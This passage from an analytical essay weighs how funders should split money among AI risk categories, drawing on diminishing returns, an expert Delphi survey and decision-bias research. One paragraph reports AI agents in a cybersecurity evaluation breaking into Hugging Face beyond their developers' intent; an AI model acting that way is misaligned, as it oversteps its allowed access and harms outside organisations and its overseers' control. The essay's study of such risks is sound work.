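The even split gets steadily worse as a rises, and the concentrated split gets better. They are equally good when a is about 0.46. At that value, ten times the money does about 2.9 times as much good. Two people who agree about the size and tractability of the risks can still disagree about whether to spread or concentrate the money if they expect returns to fall at different rates. Nobody appears to have measured a for any category of AI risk.

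### Karnofsky's ten options

In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky used diminishing returns to defend spreading money across worldviews, meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as helping farm animals or reducing global catastrophic risks. In his example, one of ten worldviews is five times as good to fund as each of the others, and giving a worldview ten times the money achieves only twice as much.

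One unit is the good that a tenth of the budget does in an ordinary option. In the best option, a tenth of the budget does 5 units and the whole budget does twice that, or 10. An even split does 5 units in the best option and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, which is 40% more than putting the whole budget into the best option.

The funder could get more than 14 units, however. If the returns follow a power law, a is the logarithm of 2 to base 10, about 0.30, and the exponent 1/(1−a) is about 1.43. Raising 5 to that power gives 10, so the best option should get ten times as much as each of the others. It therefore gets 10/19 of the budget, about 53%, and each of the others gets about 5%. The best option then yields 8.24 units and the other nine yield 7.42 together, for a total of about 15.7.

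The even split does only 11% less good than that. But because returns diminish so steeply here, the best split would reach the same 14 units with 69% of the budget. An even split therefore wastes 31% of the money in the example that makes the best-known case for spreading. This doesn't count against Karnofsky, who wrote that diversifying across worldviews does not mean dividing resources evenly between them. Karnofsky's later post, *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), proposed dividing the money into "buckets" for different worldviews, sized partly by how plausible each worldview was and how much was at stake if it was right.

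He also limited the 2016 argument to options with reasonably similar expected value. If one option offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, he said, this probably outweighs diminishing returns. The model supports this, since concentrating beats an even split when the best option is more than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 100 times as good, concentrating yields 200 units and an even split yields 109. The best split in that case puts about 99% into one option and yields barely more than 200. This limit matters for AI risks because people who object to an even split often believe that the risks differ by this much.

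Karnofsky thought that ignorance strengthened the case for spreading the budget. Suppose that one of the ten options is worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. The even split now yields at least 1,008 units, while putting everything into the apparent best yields about 208 on average. The gap is so large because the options have become almost equally good bets. Any of them might be the one worth 1,000, so the apparent best has an expected value of about 104 and each of the others about 101. Uncertainty is a reason for more equal shares only if it brings the expected values closer together. If one option still had five times the expected value of each of the others, the best shares would still be 53% for that option and 5% for each of the others.

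Karnofsky's figure for diminishing returns was an intuition about particular causes at a particular time. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in an area such as risks from advanced AI, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. He gave cash transfers to the global poor as an exception. The field has since grown far beyond that level. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If Karnofsky's curve still applied, this sixfold increase would do only about 1.7 times as much good.

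There are signs that the curve has shifted. Coefficient Giving reports finding many opportunities that excite its staff, though a grantmaker's enthusiasm doesn't measure returns. Its main constraint is staff time, and it sees more promising projects in the field than people to work on them. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from August 2026, similarly justifies early grants to new organisations on the grounds that a lot of money may soon arrive and the field has too few organisations to absorb it. Organisations need time to hire, so returns probably fall faster within a single year than over several. A funder planning for several years should therefore assume a higher value of a, which makes her best split more concentrated.

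Karnofsky recommended this kind of diversification only to large funders. He did not think it made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, which fits the argument that a small donor should pick one cause. He also saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with a few colleagues to give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns after that. This is a good reason for a large foundation to have somebody working on each promising category, but it doesn't justify giving each category the same amount of money.

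### What other funders already spend

Returns diminish with everyone's spending, whoever provides the money. If other funders already spend oᵢ on category i and returns are logarithmic, a newcomer who adds xᵢ produces a benefit of wᵢ ln(oᵢ + xᵢ). Her first dollar in that category has a marginal return of wᵢ/oᵢ. The weight is in turn proportional to the size of the risk multiplied by its tractability, so

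marginal return ∝ size × tractability ÷ existing spending

Philanthropists call these three factors importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Oehlsen describes them as Open Philanthropy's other main framework for choosing causes. Under the formula, a category that gets little money is neglected only if its weight would justify more.

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and other funders already spend 80, 10 and 10 units on the large, middle and small risks. The marginal returns are 0.0075, 0.03 and 0.01. A newcomer with 20 units should put them all into the middle risk, where a dollar initially does four times as much good as in the large one. That would lower the middle risk's marginal return to 0.01, the same as the small risk's. If she had more, she should divide the next 13.3 units between the middle and small risks in a ratio of three to one. After that, the large risk would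 also be worth adding to, and she should divide any further money among all three in proportion to the weights.

She could also have divided her 20 units by one of the simpler rules:

| How the newcomer divides 20 units | Good done, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| All to the middle risk | 100% |
| Evenly | 77% |
| In proportion to expected harm (12, 6, 2) | 74% |
| All to the large risk | 41% |

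The even split beats the proportional one here because it sends less money to a risk that others have already funded well. Putting everything into the largest risk is the worst of the four options. The objection to an even split is therefore strongest when applied to the whole field's spending, or to a funder who provides most of it. A critic who applies it to a newcomer's budget also has to say what everyone else is funding.

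The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, applies this reasoning to part of its work. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026), Zaremba wrote that large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems against AI-assisted attacks, so the foundation expects to concentrate on important institutions with fewer resources. A well-funded category can also have neglected parts. Zaremba acknowledged that AI companies invest substantially in the safety of their own models, but thought the field still needed independent evaluators and public infrastructure.

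Neglectedness is also hard to judge because much of the relevant spending isn't labeled "AI safety". A bank that improves its computer security reduces the harm from AI misuse, and an AI company that makes its product more reliable reduces mistakes. A funder who counts only charitable grants will think misuse and mistakes are more neglected than they are.

### Funders who wait for one another

If all funders agreed on the weights, they would also agree on the best overall allocation for the field and would only need to tell each other their plans. Coordination is harder when each funder has its own favourite category and all of them also care about another one, because each would like somebody else to pay for the shared category.

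In an invented example, two foundations have 10 units each to spend. The first cares about misuse and structural risks, the second about misalignment and structural risks. Each values the outcome at the logarithm of spending on the risk that only it cares about plus the logarithm of total spending on structural risks. If they decide separately, each gives 3.33 units to structural risks and 6.67 to its other risk. Neither would gain by changing its split, since both of the risks it cares about already have 6.67 units. But if each gave 5 units to structural risks, for a total of 10, both would be better off, by as much as if their budgets had each grown by 6%. They give too little when they decide separately because spending on structural risks benefits both foundations, and each counts only its own half of the benefit.

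If the first foundation declares that it will give structural risks nothing, the second will respond by giving them 5 units. The first then has 10 units for misuse and still gets 5 units of work on structural risks, which it prefers to the result when they decide separately. The second is worse off. Each foundation therefore has a reason to refuse to fund structural risks and hope that the other will. If both refuse, nobody funds structural risks, even though each foundation thinks they are as important as its favourite.

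Conditional promises can solve this. If each foundation agrees to match whatever the other gives to structural risks, every dollar one of them gives raises the total by two dollars. Both then choose to give 5 units, which is best for the two together.

AI safety funders already make promises of this kind. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, under which donors promise to match outside donations to a particular recipient at a set rate, for example two to one (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). When Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking system, announced its first round, Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on other funders giving another $10 million (Manifund, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2026). These pledges are for particular recipients or funding rounds, and neither arrangement sets a target for a risk category. Matching also has less effect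 than it seems to if the other donors would have given anyway.

A pooled fund also removes the temptation, because its contributors give the money before anyone chooses the projects. One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund research on misalignment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the fund's total passed £27 million in February 2026, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the fund selects projects.

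A funder might also leave a gap alone now if it expects other donors to fill it in two years. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money for the field depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving also expects new money, without knowing how much or when, but it is spending more now because organisations need time to grow before they can use later grants well.

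### What AI safety funders spend, and on what

To apply the rule to AI safety, a funder would need to know how much is already spent on each risk category. No reliable breakdown exists. Funders publish totals, and some list their grants, but they group spending by type of work, grantmaking programme or the values they hope to promote.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | How the funder describes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
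| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, as one total |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | Over $130 million in preparation by June | Biological risks, cyber risks, model safety, young people; no amount for each |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | About $200 million | AI grants among other causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, among other causes |
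| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million in the main round | Three tracks: Main, Freedom and Fairness |

The figures for Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grants come from those organisations. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, compiled the others, partly from the funders' own pages and partly by estimation. Even the totals are uncertain. Using Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025, Manifund calculated $409 million instead of $351 million because it counted a second fund with a broader purpose. Manifund's estimates for all the funders it covers add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums count some money twice, where one funder gives to another, and omit most company and government spending. On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the total in 2025 and will provide a little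 over half in 2026, so its choices largely determine how balanced philanthropic spending is.

Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Biosecurity grants also protect people from natural pandemics and from attackers who don't use AI, and the $351 million AI total may include work against misuse. The $65 million therefore shouldn't be read as its spending on misuse, or the $351 million as its spending on misalignment.

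The OpenAI Foundation's areas match the risk categories most closely. Two of its four areas, biological and cyber risks, are mostly about misuse, and model safety is mostly about misalignment. But Zaremba gave no amount for any of them, and according to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November 2026.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) is an outsider's attempt to sort the fund's grants by cause. It covers the 89 organisations that the fund recommended that year. The analyst assigned each organisation to one or two causes after a brief look at its website, then averaged a low and a high estimate for each cause. The averages were about $29.4 million for AI and about $2.6 million for biosecurity. Dividing the AI money by risk would be much harder, because an organisation that evaluates models or trains new researchers may be working on several risks.

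Announced budgets are an unreliable substitute for records of actual grants. Before its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10–20 million for its main track and estimated $2–4 million for its Freedom track. Manifund reports that the Freedom track received $31.2 million and the main track $13.5 million. Someone relying on the plan would have wrongly concluded that the Freedom track was the one short of money.

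## How unequal are AI risks, and does it matter how they are counted?

How much an even split wastes depends on how unequal the risks are. The most detailed estimates for real AI risks come from a survey of experts in late 2025. Taken at face value, they imply that an even split would waste very little. But the survey grouped all harms above a certain size into one class, so a critic who considers human extinction far worse than a $100 billion loss will get a very different answer.

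### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

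The panel rated 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

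Experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new protections specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently.

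| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The mitigated figure for false information is from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the other figures are from Saeri and colleagues. The intervals cover uncertainty about the panel's average but not the possibility that the panel is wrong. All five intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%, so the order of the five risks is uncertain.

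The panel rated the other risks only somewhat lower. Under business as usual, it gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six between 5% and 10%. Even with mitigations, none fell below 5%. One low rating, for harm to AI systems themselves, hardly counts as an estimate, because the scale was designed for harm to people and institutions and several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question.

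Comparisons between risks are less reliable than the decimals suggest, because different people rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, the results were somewhat different. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, but false information was not in the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity.

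### Which risks shrink with effort

The second scenario hints at how much spending might reduce each risk. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 7 for power centralization. For AI systems pursuing their own goals, the category closest to misalignment, it fell by 8 points to 9%, which implies it started at about 17%.

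PPC Land gives environmental harm the same starting figure as misalignment, 17%, but environmental harm fell only to 12%. A critic who recommended equal money for the two risks because they were equally large would ignore the possibility that effort achieves more against misalignment.

It is only a possibility, however. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger falls. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or the larger risks may have more room to fall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also didn't ask what the mitigations would cost or specify what they were, so an expert on environmental harm and an expert on misalignment may have had quite different efforts in mind.

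Saeri and colleagues interpret the ISO 31000 standard as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This is the objection to an even split taken literally, although the standard sets no shares. They are more cautious about their own results, which they describe as priorities based on perceived danger that don't account for how tractable each risk is. A critic of even division can cite the study as evidence that risks differ in size, but needs other evidence to show where the next dollar should go.

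### What an even split would cost on these figures

Suppose returns are logarithmic, the five risks in the table are equally tractable, and every catastrophe is equally bad. A risk's weight is then its share of the total chance of catastrophe. The weights are about 24%, 23%, 20%, 18% and 14%, close to the 20% that an even split gives each risk. An even split wastes 1.6% of the budget, according to the cost formula for logarithmic returns.

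For a funder with $100 million, that is $1.6 million. If she paid for a $2 million study whose only benefit was to tell her the best share for each risk, she would have been better off splitting her money evenly.

The result holds under some other assumptions. If returns diminish slowly, so that ten times the money does 6.3 times as much good, the waste rises to about 6%. If each weight instead reflects how far the risk fell under mitigation, the waste is about 2%. Choosing the end of each of the five intervals that makes the risks as unequal as possible raises the waste to about 10%.

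The published ranges put all 24 risks between 5% and 21.5%, with at least 18 at or above 10%. If returns are logarithmic and the risks are equally tractable, an even split would waste at most about 13%. An even 24-way split is therefore not obviously absurd if the panel is right and every catastrophe counts the same.

The calculation also assumes that the categories are separate, but they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If those two categories covered the same catastrophes, a five-way even split would give that one danger 40% of the budget when its weight was only 31%. Competitive dynamics raises a similar problem. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race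 between companies might lead to a deadly cyberattack that a careful company would have prevented, and an expert on competition and an expert on cyberattacks could both include it in their estimates.

### One class for every catastrophe

The biggest difficulty is that "catastrophic" covers harms of very different sizes. Under the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, experts are supposed to use the highest level that applies in any of ten areas of harm. The top level includes both an existential threat to humanity and a harm costing $100 billion, about a thousandth of a year's world output.

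At the threshold, the scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are imprecise. They suggest, for instance, that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks did more damage than that every year.

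Average severity hides the difference even more. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and scores each risk by averaging these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Yet each step up the scale multiplies the financial loss by roughly a hundred or more. For example, if one risk is certain to cause a severe loss of $1 billion, and another has an equal chance of causing a substantial loss of $10 million or a catastrophic loss of $1 trillion, both score 4, but the expected loss is $1 billion for the first and about $500 billion for the second.

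The top five risks in the study score between 3.44 and 3.49. On a scale like this, risks with nearly identical scores can differ in expected harm by a factor of hundreds, so we can't conclude from the scores that the risks deserve similar budgets.

Forecasts that use a stricter definition of catastrophe are far lower. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and skilled forecasters about catastrophes that kill about 800 million people, instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimates for such a catastrophe from AI by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournament also produced an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. These figures are for AI as a whole, so they can't be used to weight individual risks such as misuse and misalignment.

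These estimates do show how much the expected death toll could depend on the worst cases. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths has an expected toll of 2.8 million. A 21.5% chance of one million deaths has an expected toll of 215,000, about a thirteenth as much. But if the chance of the larger disaster is only 0.01%, its expected toll is 80,000, less than half that of the smaller one. The comparison is crude because it mixes different panels and counts each disaster at its minimum size. Still, which kind of disaster accounts for most of the expected deaths depends on which end of the tournament's range is used.

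### How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe?

Suppose five risks are equally tractable and equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but one would cause a worse catastrophe than the others. If returns are logarithmic, the loss from splitting resources evenly rises quickly with the difference in severity.

| How many times as bad the worst one is | Its weight | Waste from an even split |
|---|---|---|
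| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 26% |
| 10 | 71% | 46% |
| 36 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 96% | 75% |

If one risk has 90% of the weight because it could end humanity, an even split wastes about 68% of the budget. If all catastrophes count equally, whatever their size, the same split wastes 1.6% by the panel's figures. The objection therefore depends on how to count severity beyond the threshold, which a survey of probabilities cannot settle.

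The case for counting extinction in full is that people who would rather prevent a million deaths than a thousand have no obvious reason to stop counting at a million. On this view, killing all eight billion people alive would be 8,000 times as bad as killing one million. A 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8 million deaths, while a 20% chance of a disaster that kills one million has an expected toll of 200,000, so the less likely risk is 40 times as large. Anyone who also values the generations who would never be born will put the ratio higher.

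A defender of the even split can accept all of this and still point out that the ratio of 40 depends on a probability nobody knows well. If the chance of extinction is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the ratio falls to 4, and the waste from an even split among five such risks falls from 69% to 20%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about subjects with no historical record to start from, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about subjects such as cybercrime. A tenfold difference of opinion about the chance of extinction is therefore not unusual.

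She might also refuse to let severity count without limit. Otherwise, someone can always describe a disaster so vast that even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would absorb the whole budget. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and one way to avoid it is to cap how much any single disaster can count. But a cap at the study's threshold would imply that killing everybody is no worse than killing a million people, which few people would accept. A more generous cap that let extinction count for only ten times as much as an ordinary catastrophe would weaken the objection but not remove it, because an even split would still waste 46%.

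A public agency might reason differently, because its duty may be to keep each danger below an acceptable level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for governing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. An agency that adopted this standard would have to act on at least 18 of the 24 risks. Its spending on each would depend on the cost of reducing that risk to a tolerable level, so the standard is a reason to address many risks but not to fund them equally.

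The most practical reply is that the worst outcomes may not all belong to one category. A misaligned system might try to end humanity, but so might a person with a biological weapon designed by AI, and a race between companies could make either more likely. If two of the five risks share the 90% equally, the waste from an even split falls from 68% to 42%. If three share it, the waste is 20%. A critic who says extinction should dominate the budget therefore also has to show that it would come mainly from one of the listed risks.

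She could respond by putting every route to extinction under a single heading. That would restore her 68% without changing the risks themselves, because an even split depends partly on how the risks are grouped.

### How the list decides the shares

An even split across Shah and colleagues' four categories gives misuse and misalignment 25% each. Suppose a funder divides misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and political manipulation, and leaves the other three categories as they are. Each of the six categories then gets about 17%, so misuse's total share rises to 50% and misalignment's falls to about 17%, though the funder has learned nothing new about either risk.

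The lists that people actually use differ even more. The Delphi study's 24 risks fall into seven domains. The domain for malicious actors and misuse has three risks, while the one for AI system safety, failures and limitations has six, including misalignment.

| How the funder splits evenly | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Among Shah and colleagues' four categories | 25% | 25% |
| Among the same categories, with misuse divided into three | 50% | 17% |
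| Among the seven domains, then evenly within each | 14% | 2% |
| Among the 24 risks | 13% | 4% |

The table counts only the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals as misalignment. The risk called "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with it, and a funder who counted both would double the last two figures. Misalignment would still get at most about 8%, a third of its share under the four-category list.

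Under an even split, anyone who wants more money for a subject can argue for dividing it into more categories, and each such argument may be sensible. For example, an expert on biological weapons could argue, with good reason, that engineered viruses and toxins need different defences and should be separate categories. If the funder agreed, spending on biological weapons would double or nearly double.

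Some events could be counted under several risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One funder might record the break-in as misalignment because the agents did something their developers didn't intend, another as the kind of security failure that people misusing AI exploit, and a third as a structural risk because many agents were involved and several organisations' precautions failed.

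Defenders of the even split could fix the list of risks in advance and justify it. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they require, which would at least stop a funder from dividing a category just to increase its share. A funder could instead draw the boundaries so that each category contains about the same expected harm. An even split would then be close to a proportional one, but the funder would have to estimate the harms first, and the main attraction of splitting evenly was avoiding those estimates.

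In principle, the critic's rules don't have this problem. If misuse has an expected harm of 6 and she divides it into parts with harms of 3, 2 and 1, a proportional split gives the parts the same total that misuse would get undivided. The equal-marginal-return rule also leaves the total unchanged, as long as the division only renames the opportunities to spend money. This is an advantage over the even split, but in practice it holds only if her estimates of the parts add up to her estimate of the whole.

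### How people divide money when the list changes

How options are grouped affects people's judgments and allocations, which psychologists and economists call partition dependence. The best-known evidence about money comes from retirement savings. In *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (2001), the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked university employees to divide their contributions between two funds. One group was offered a stock fund and a bond fund, a second the stock fund and a balanced fund (half stocks and half bonds), and a third the bond fund and the balanced fund.

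| Funds on offer | Average share of money in stocks | Share under an exact even split |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and bonds | 54% | 50% |
| Stocks and balanced | 73% | 75% |
| Bonds and balanced | 35% | 25% |

Employees who wanted a particular mix could have come much closer to it. To hold 54% in stocks, for example, they could have put 8% in the stock fund and 92% in the balanced fund. But the average share in stocks roughly followed what an even split between the two funds would have produced.

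In another of their experiments, people choosing from five funds put 68% of their money into stocks when most of the funds held stocks, and 43% when most held bonds or similar investments. Splitting the money evenly across the funds would have produced a larger gap, so people's own preferences had some effect.

Real savers may be less influenced by the menu of funds than the experiments suggest. In *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (2006), Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang examined the records of more than half a million participants in company retirement plans. The proportion of stock funds on offer had little effect on how much people put into stocks, though they still tended to divide their money evenly among the funds they had chosen, usually three or four.

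The effect also occurs outside investing. In six studies reported in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation* (2005), Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb changed how options were grouped while keeping the options the same. Grouping affected how people allocated money to beneficiaries, how they spread enjoyable experiences over time, and what they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker for people with more experience telling the options apart and for people with strong preferences.

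None of these studies tested professional grantmakers, who have more information and more time. The last result suggests that a foundation with firm views about AI risks would be less susceptible than a saver with no opinion about bonds. It also suggests that boards are most susceptible when they find the risks hard to compare. They are then likely to divide their money based on the headings in their budget spreadsheet, even if they have never adopted an even split as a policy.

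### Why the critic's estimates depend on the list too

Probability judgments show the same pattern. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems keep a car from starting. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, followed by "all other problems". They attributed 7.8% of failures to the last item. A second group saw the list with three of the named causes removed. "All other problems" now included those three, so by the first group's estimates it should have received 46.8%. The second group gave it only 14%.

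A short list of AI risks could have the same effect. If it includes cyberattacks and biological weapons but leaves slow social changes to an "other" category, people may underestimate the risk from those changes simply because the list doesn't mention them specifically. A critic who then proposed dividing resources in proportion to the estimated risks would give slow social changes too little.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen proposed that the bias arises because people start by assigning every event on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias both for separate events and for numerical ranges. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but even experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, showed some.

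In a simple version of this explanation, a person's estimate for each item is the average of what they believe and an equal probability for every item. Suppose a critic believes that misuse and misalignment each account for 40% of the total harm from AI, structural risks for 15% and mistakes for 5%. With four categories, she would estimate misuse at halfway between 40% and 25%, or 32.5%. If someone divided misuse into three categories, her estimates for the three would add up to halfway between 40% and 50%, or 45%. Her estimate for misalignment would fall from 32.5% to about 28%.

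In this example, dividing misuse raises its share of a proportional budget by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 25 points under an even split. The critic's rule therefore still depends on how the risks are listed, though less than an even split does. This dependence weakens as people adjust further from equal probabilities, but someone who knows almost nothing about the risks will end up with an even split anyway.

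The five levels of severity in the Delphi study are also a list, so an expert who started with equal probabilities would begin with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The panel's highest estimates are 21.5%, 21.0% and 18.0%. Their closeness to 20% could be a coincidence, and the experts may have moved far from where they began over three rounds. The study used the same five levels throughout, so it can't show how much they affected the answers. But if the levels did affect the answers, they would have raised the estimates for unlikely catastrophes and made the risks look more alike.

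Suppose the experts believed that one risk had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and four others had a 2% chance each. If they started from 20% for every risk and adjusted only halfway toward their beliefs, they would report 20% for the first and 11% for each of the others. An even split among the five would waste about 3% of the budget based on the reported figures, but 46% based on their actual beliefs.

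Partition dependence therefore gives the defender of the even split a reason to distrust the critic's estimates, but it also gives the critic a reason to think that a survey reporting similar risks has understated the differences between them. A funder could test for either problem by asking for the same estimates twice, with different lists of risks and different numbers of severity levels. If the resulting budget changes substantially, it depends on how the risks and severity levels were divided.

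## What does it cost to overestimate one risk?

A critic who wants to replace the even split with an uneven one has to estimate the weights, and her estimates will contain errors. If she overestimates every risk by a factor of three, the shares don't change. She misallocates money only when she gets one risk wrong relative to the others, and there is a statistical reason to expect this error in whichever risk she ranks highest.

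### Why the top-ranked risk looks too large

Suppose three risks each have a true expected harm of 10. An analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, and the errors are independent. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 13.75, because it is 15 unless all three errors are downward, which happens one time in eight. For the same reason, the lowest averages 6.25. The estimates differ three quarters of the time, and splitting the budget in proportion to them then gives either 60/20/20 or 43/43/14, although the risks deserve equal shares. With logarithmic returns, the first split wastes 13% of the money and the second wastes 11%.

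Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The bias comes from the selection, since an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

The more risks a funder ranks, the more they tend to overestimate the top one. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment*, consider equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors. With two options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.74 with 15. If individual estimates are equally noisy, a funder who ranks two dozen narrow risks should therefore distrust the top estimate more than a funder who ranks four broad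 categories.

The average overestimate of the chosen option shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations, according to a table Smith and Winkler published in 2007 to correct an error in their original paper. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07, and she picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper had understated the overestimate at a gap of one standard deviation, giving it as only 0.22.

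None of this necessarily leads to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will achieve. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, so a donor who gives everything to one cause can ignore the curse. A funder who divides her money in proportion to her estimates can't ignore it, because each estimate determines how much a risk receives. She will give too much to the risk she ranks highest and too little to the one she ranks lowest, even if her ranking is correct.

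Unequal reliability makes this worse because it can also put the wrong option first. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When the errors in the evaluator's estimates had a standard deviation of 50, the evaluator overestimated the top-ranked programme by about 25%. titotal then made the errors four times as large for half the programmes, without making those programmes better or worse on average. One of these speculative programmes now ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by funding the top-ranked programme from the other half.

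The AI risks with the least evidence behind them, such as misalignment, are like the speculative programmes. High and low estimates of these risks are both more likely to be partly due to error, so a poorly understood risk can end up at the top or bottom of the list by mistake.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior guess, meaning what the funder would have believed without the analysis. If she has no reason to expect one category to be larger than another, the natural prior guess is the average across categories. Each estimate then moves part of the way towards this common mean, which is why statisticians call the method shrinkage. For normal distributions the rule is

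adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

where both spreads are standard deviations. In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for the well-evidenced programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this adjustment, the evaluator picked the right kind of programme 75% of the time, compared with about 30% before.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder believes the true expected harm of AI risks averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4. Her analysts estimate the expected harm at 20 for misalignment, 16 for misuse and 2 for structural risks. The error in these estimates has a standard deviation of 2 for misuse and 8 for the other two.

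| Risk category | Estimate | α | Adjusted estimate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20 | 0.2 | 12 | 53% | 34% |
| Misuse | 16 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 42% | 42% |
| Structural risks | 2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 5% | 24% |

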